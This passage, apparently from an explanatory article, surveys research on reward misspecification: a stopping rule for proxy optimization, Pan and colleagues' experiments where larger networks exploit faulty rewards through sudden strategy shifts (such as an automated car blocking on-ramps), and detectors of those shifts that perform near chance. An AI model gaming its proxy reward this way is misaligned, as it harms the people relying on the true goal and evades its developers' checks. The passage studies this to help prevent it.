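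The paper derives a stopping rule from this. If a developer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, training should stop when the proxy's gain per unit of movement falls below sin θ times the gain per unit from moving straight in the proxy's direction. In the example, the angle is about 27 degrees, so the threshold is 0.63 points per unit. The proxy gains 1.41 points per unit on the first stretch and 0.45 on the second, so the rule stops the assistant at (10, 10).

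In simulated mazes and other small tasks with randomly generated rewards, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. The stopping rule prevented every such fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the task. It often stops when continuing would have helped, because it guards against every true reward within the angle θ of the proxy. The rule also needs an upper limit on θ, and the guarantee no longer holds if the developer underestimates the angle.

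### Sudden shifts

Optimizing a proxy harder can change a system's behavior gradually, but the system may also discover a different strategy. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested nine faulty rewards in four simulated tasks, training networks whose sizes differed by a factor of 100 to 10,000. The paper sorted the faulty rewards into three kinds: misweighted rewards; wrongly conceived rewards, which use a different measure of what people want; and too narrowly scoped rewards, which measure the right thing in only some places or times.

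| Kind of fault | Task and proxy | True reward fell as networks grew | Sudden shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighted | Traffic: too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Misweighted | Traffic: too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Misweighted | Pandemic: too little weight on health | No | No |
| Misweighted | Plane game: too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Wrongly conceived | Traffic: average speed instead of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
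| Wrongly conceived | Pandemic: political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Wrongly conceived | Plane game: a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Wrongly conceived | Diabetes: health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |
| Too narrow | Traffic: speed measured only near the junction | Yes | Yes |

True reward fell for only one of the four misweighted rewards, but for three of the four wrongly conceived ones and the single narrow one. Nine cases are too few to estimate rates. The results also depend on what "harder" means. In the plane game with too little weight on smooth movement, true reward did not fall as networks grew, but it rose and then fell when Pan and colleagues trained an agent for longer.

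In the traffic task, small networks let the automated car join the highway, and only those above a certain size stopped it on the ramp, creating the blocked on-ramps that Laidlaw and colleagues also saw. Results from the smaller networks gave little warning of this because those networks hadn't learned to do it. Gao and colleagues' curves may be smooth because optimization mostly changed how common familiar kinds of reply were, and no similar exploit was available.

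Proxies that correlated very highly with the true reward did not fail, but some with a moderately high correlation did. Among the tasks tested, only replacing commuting time with average speed produced a negative correlation, and it was among the worst failures.

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect the shifts without measuring the true reward, by comparing each network's actions with those of a smaller, trusted network. Each of their three detectors did about as well as guessing, or worse, on at least one of five tests. The networks were tiny by current standards, and a detector with a better model of the task might be more accurate.

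### Which near misses are mild

Misweighted goals are among the least harmful. They did little or no harm over a wide range of weights, and serious harm mainly where a small change in weight switched the system to a different strategy. A developer who knows roughly what options a system has can often tell whether such a switch is close. Goals that differ from the intended one by light-tailed, independent noise do even less harm, because a harder search always finds something better, though never as good as its score suggests.

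Correlated proxies do much worse. Length, average speed and stock formats rose with what people wanted until a system became able to increase them separately. The true reward then fell, sometimes without warning. A high correlation before optimization is weak evidence of safety, and agreement among several reward models is only somewhat stronger. Goals that leave out an attribute are also dangerous once a system can sacrifice that attribute to score higher, as in the pandemic task.

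Goals that diverge from the intended one only at extremes remain the least tested. In theory, they can be harmless up to any chosen level of optimization and useless or worse beyond it, and ordinary measurements don't show where that level is. Kwa and colleagues found no error of this kind in two reward models, but neither their sampling nor their search could rule one out. Most of the experiments on language models use a larger model or an automated judge as the standard of truth, so they don't capture mistakes that people would make in judging the replies, such as an engineer approving subtly flawed code.
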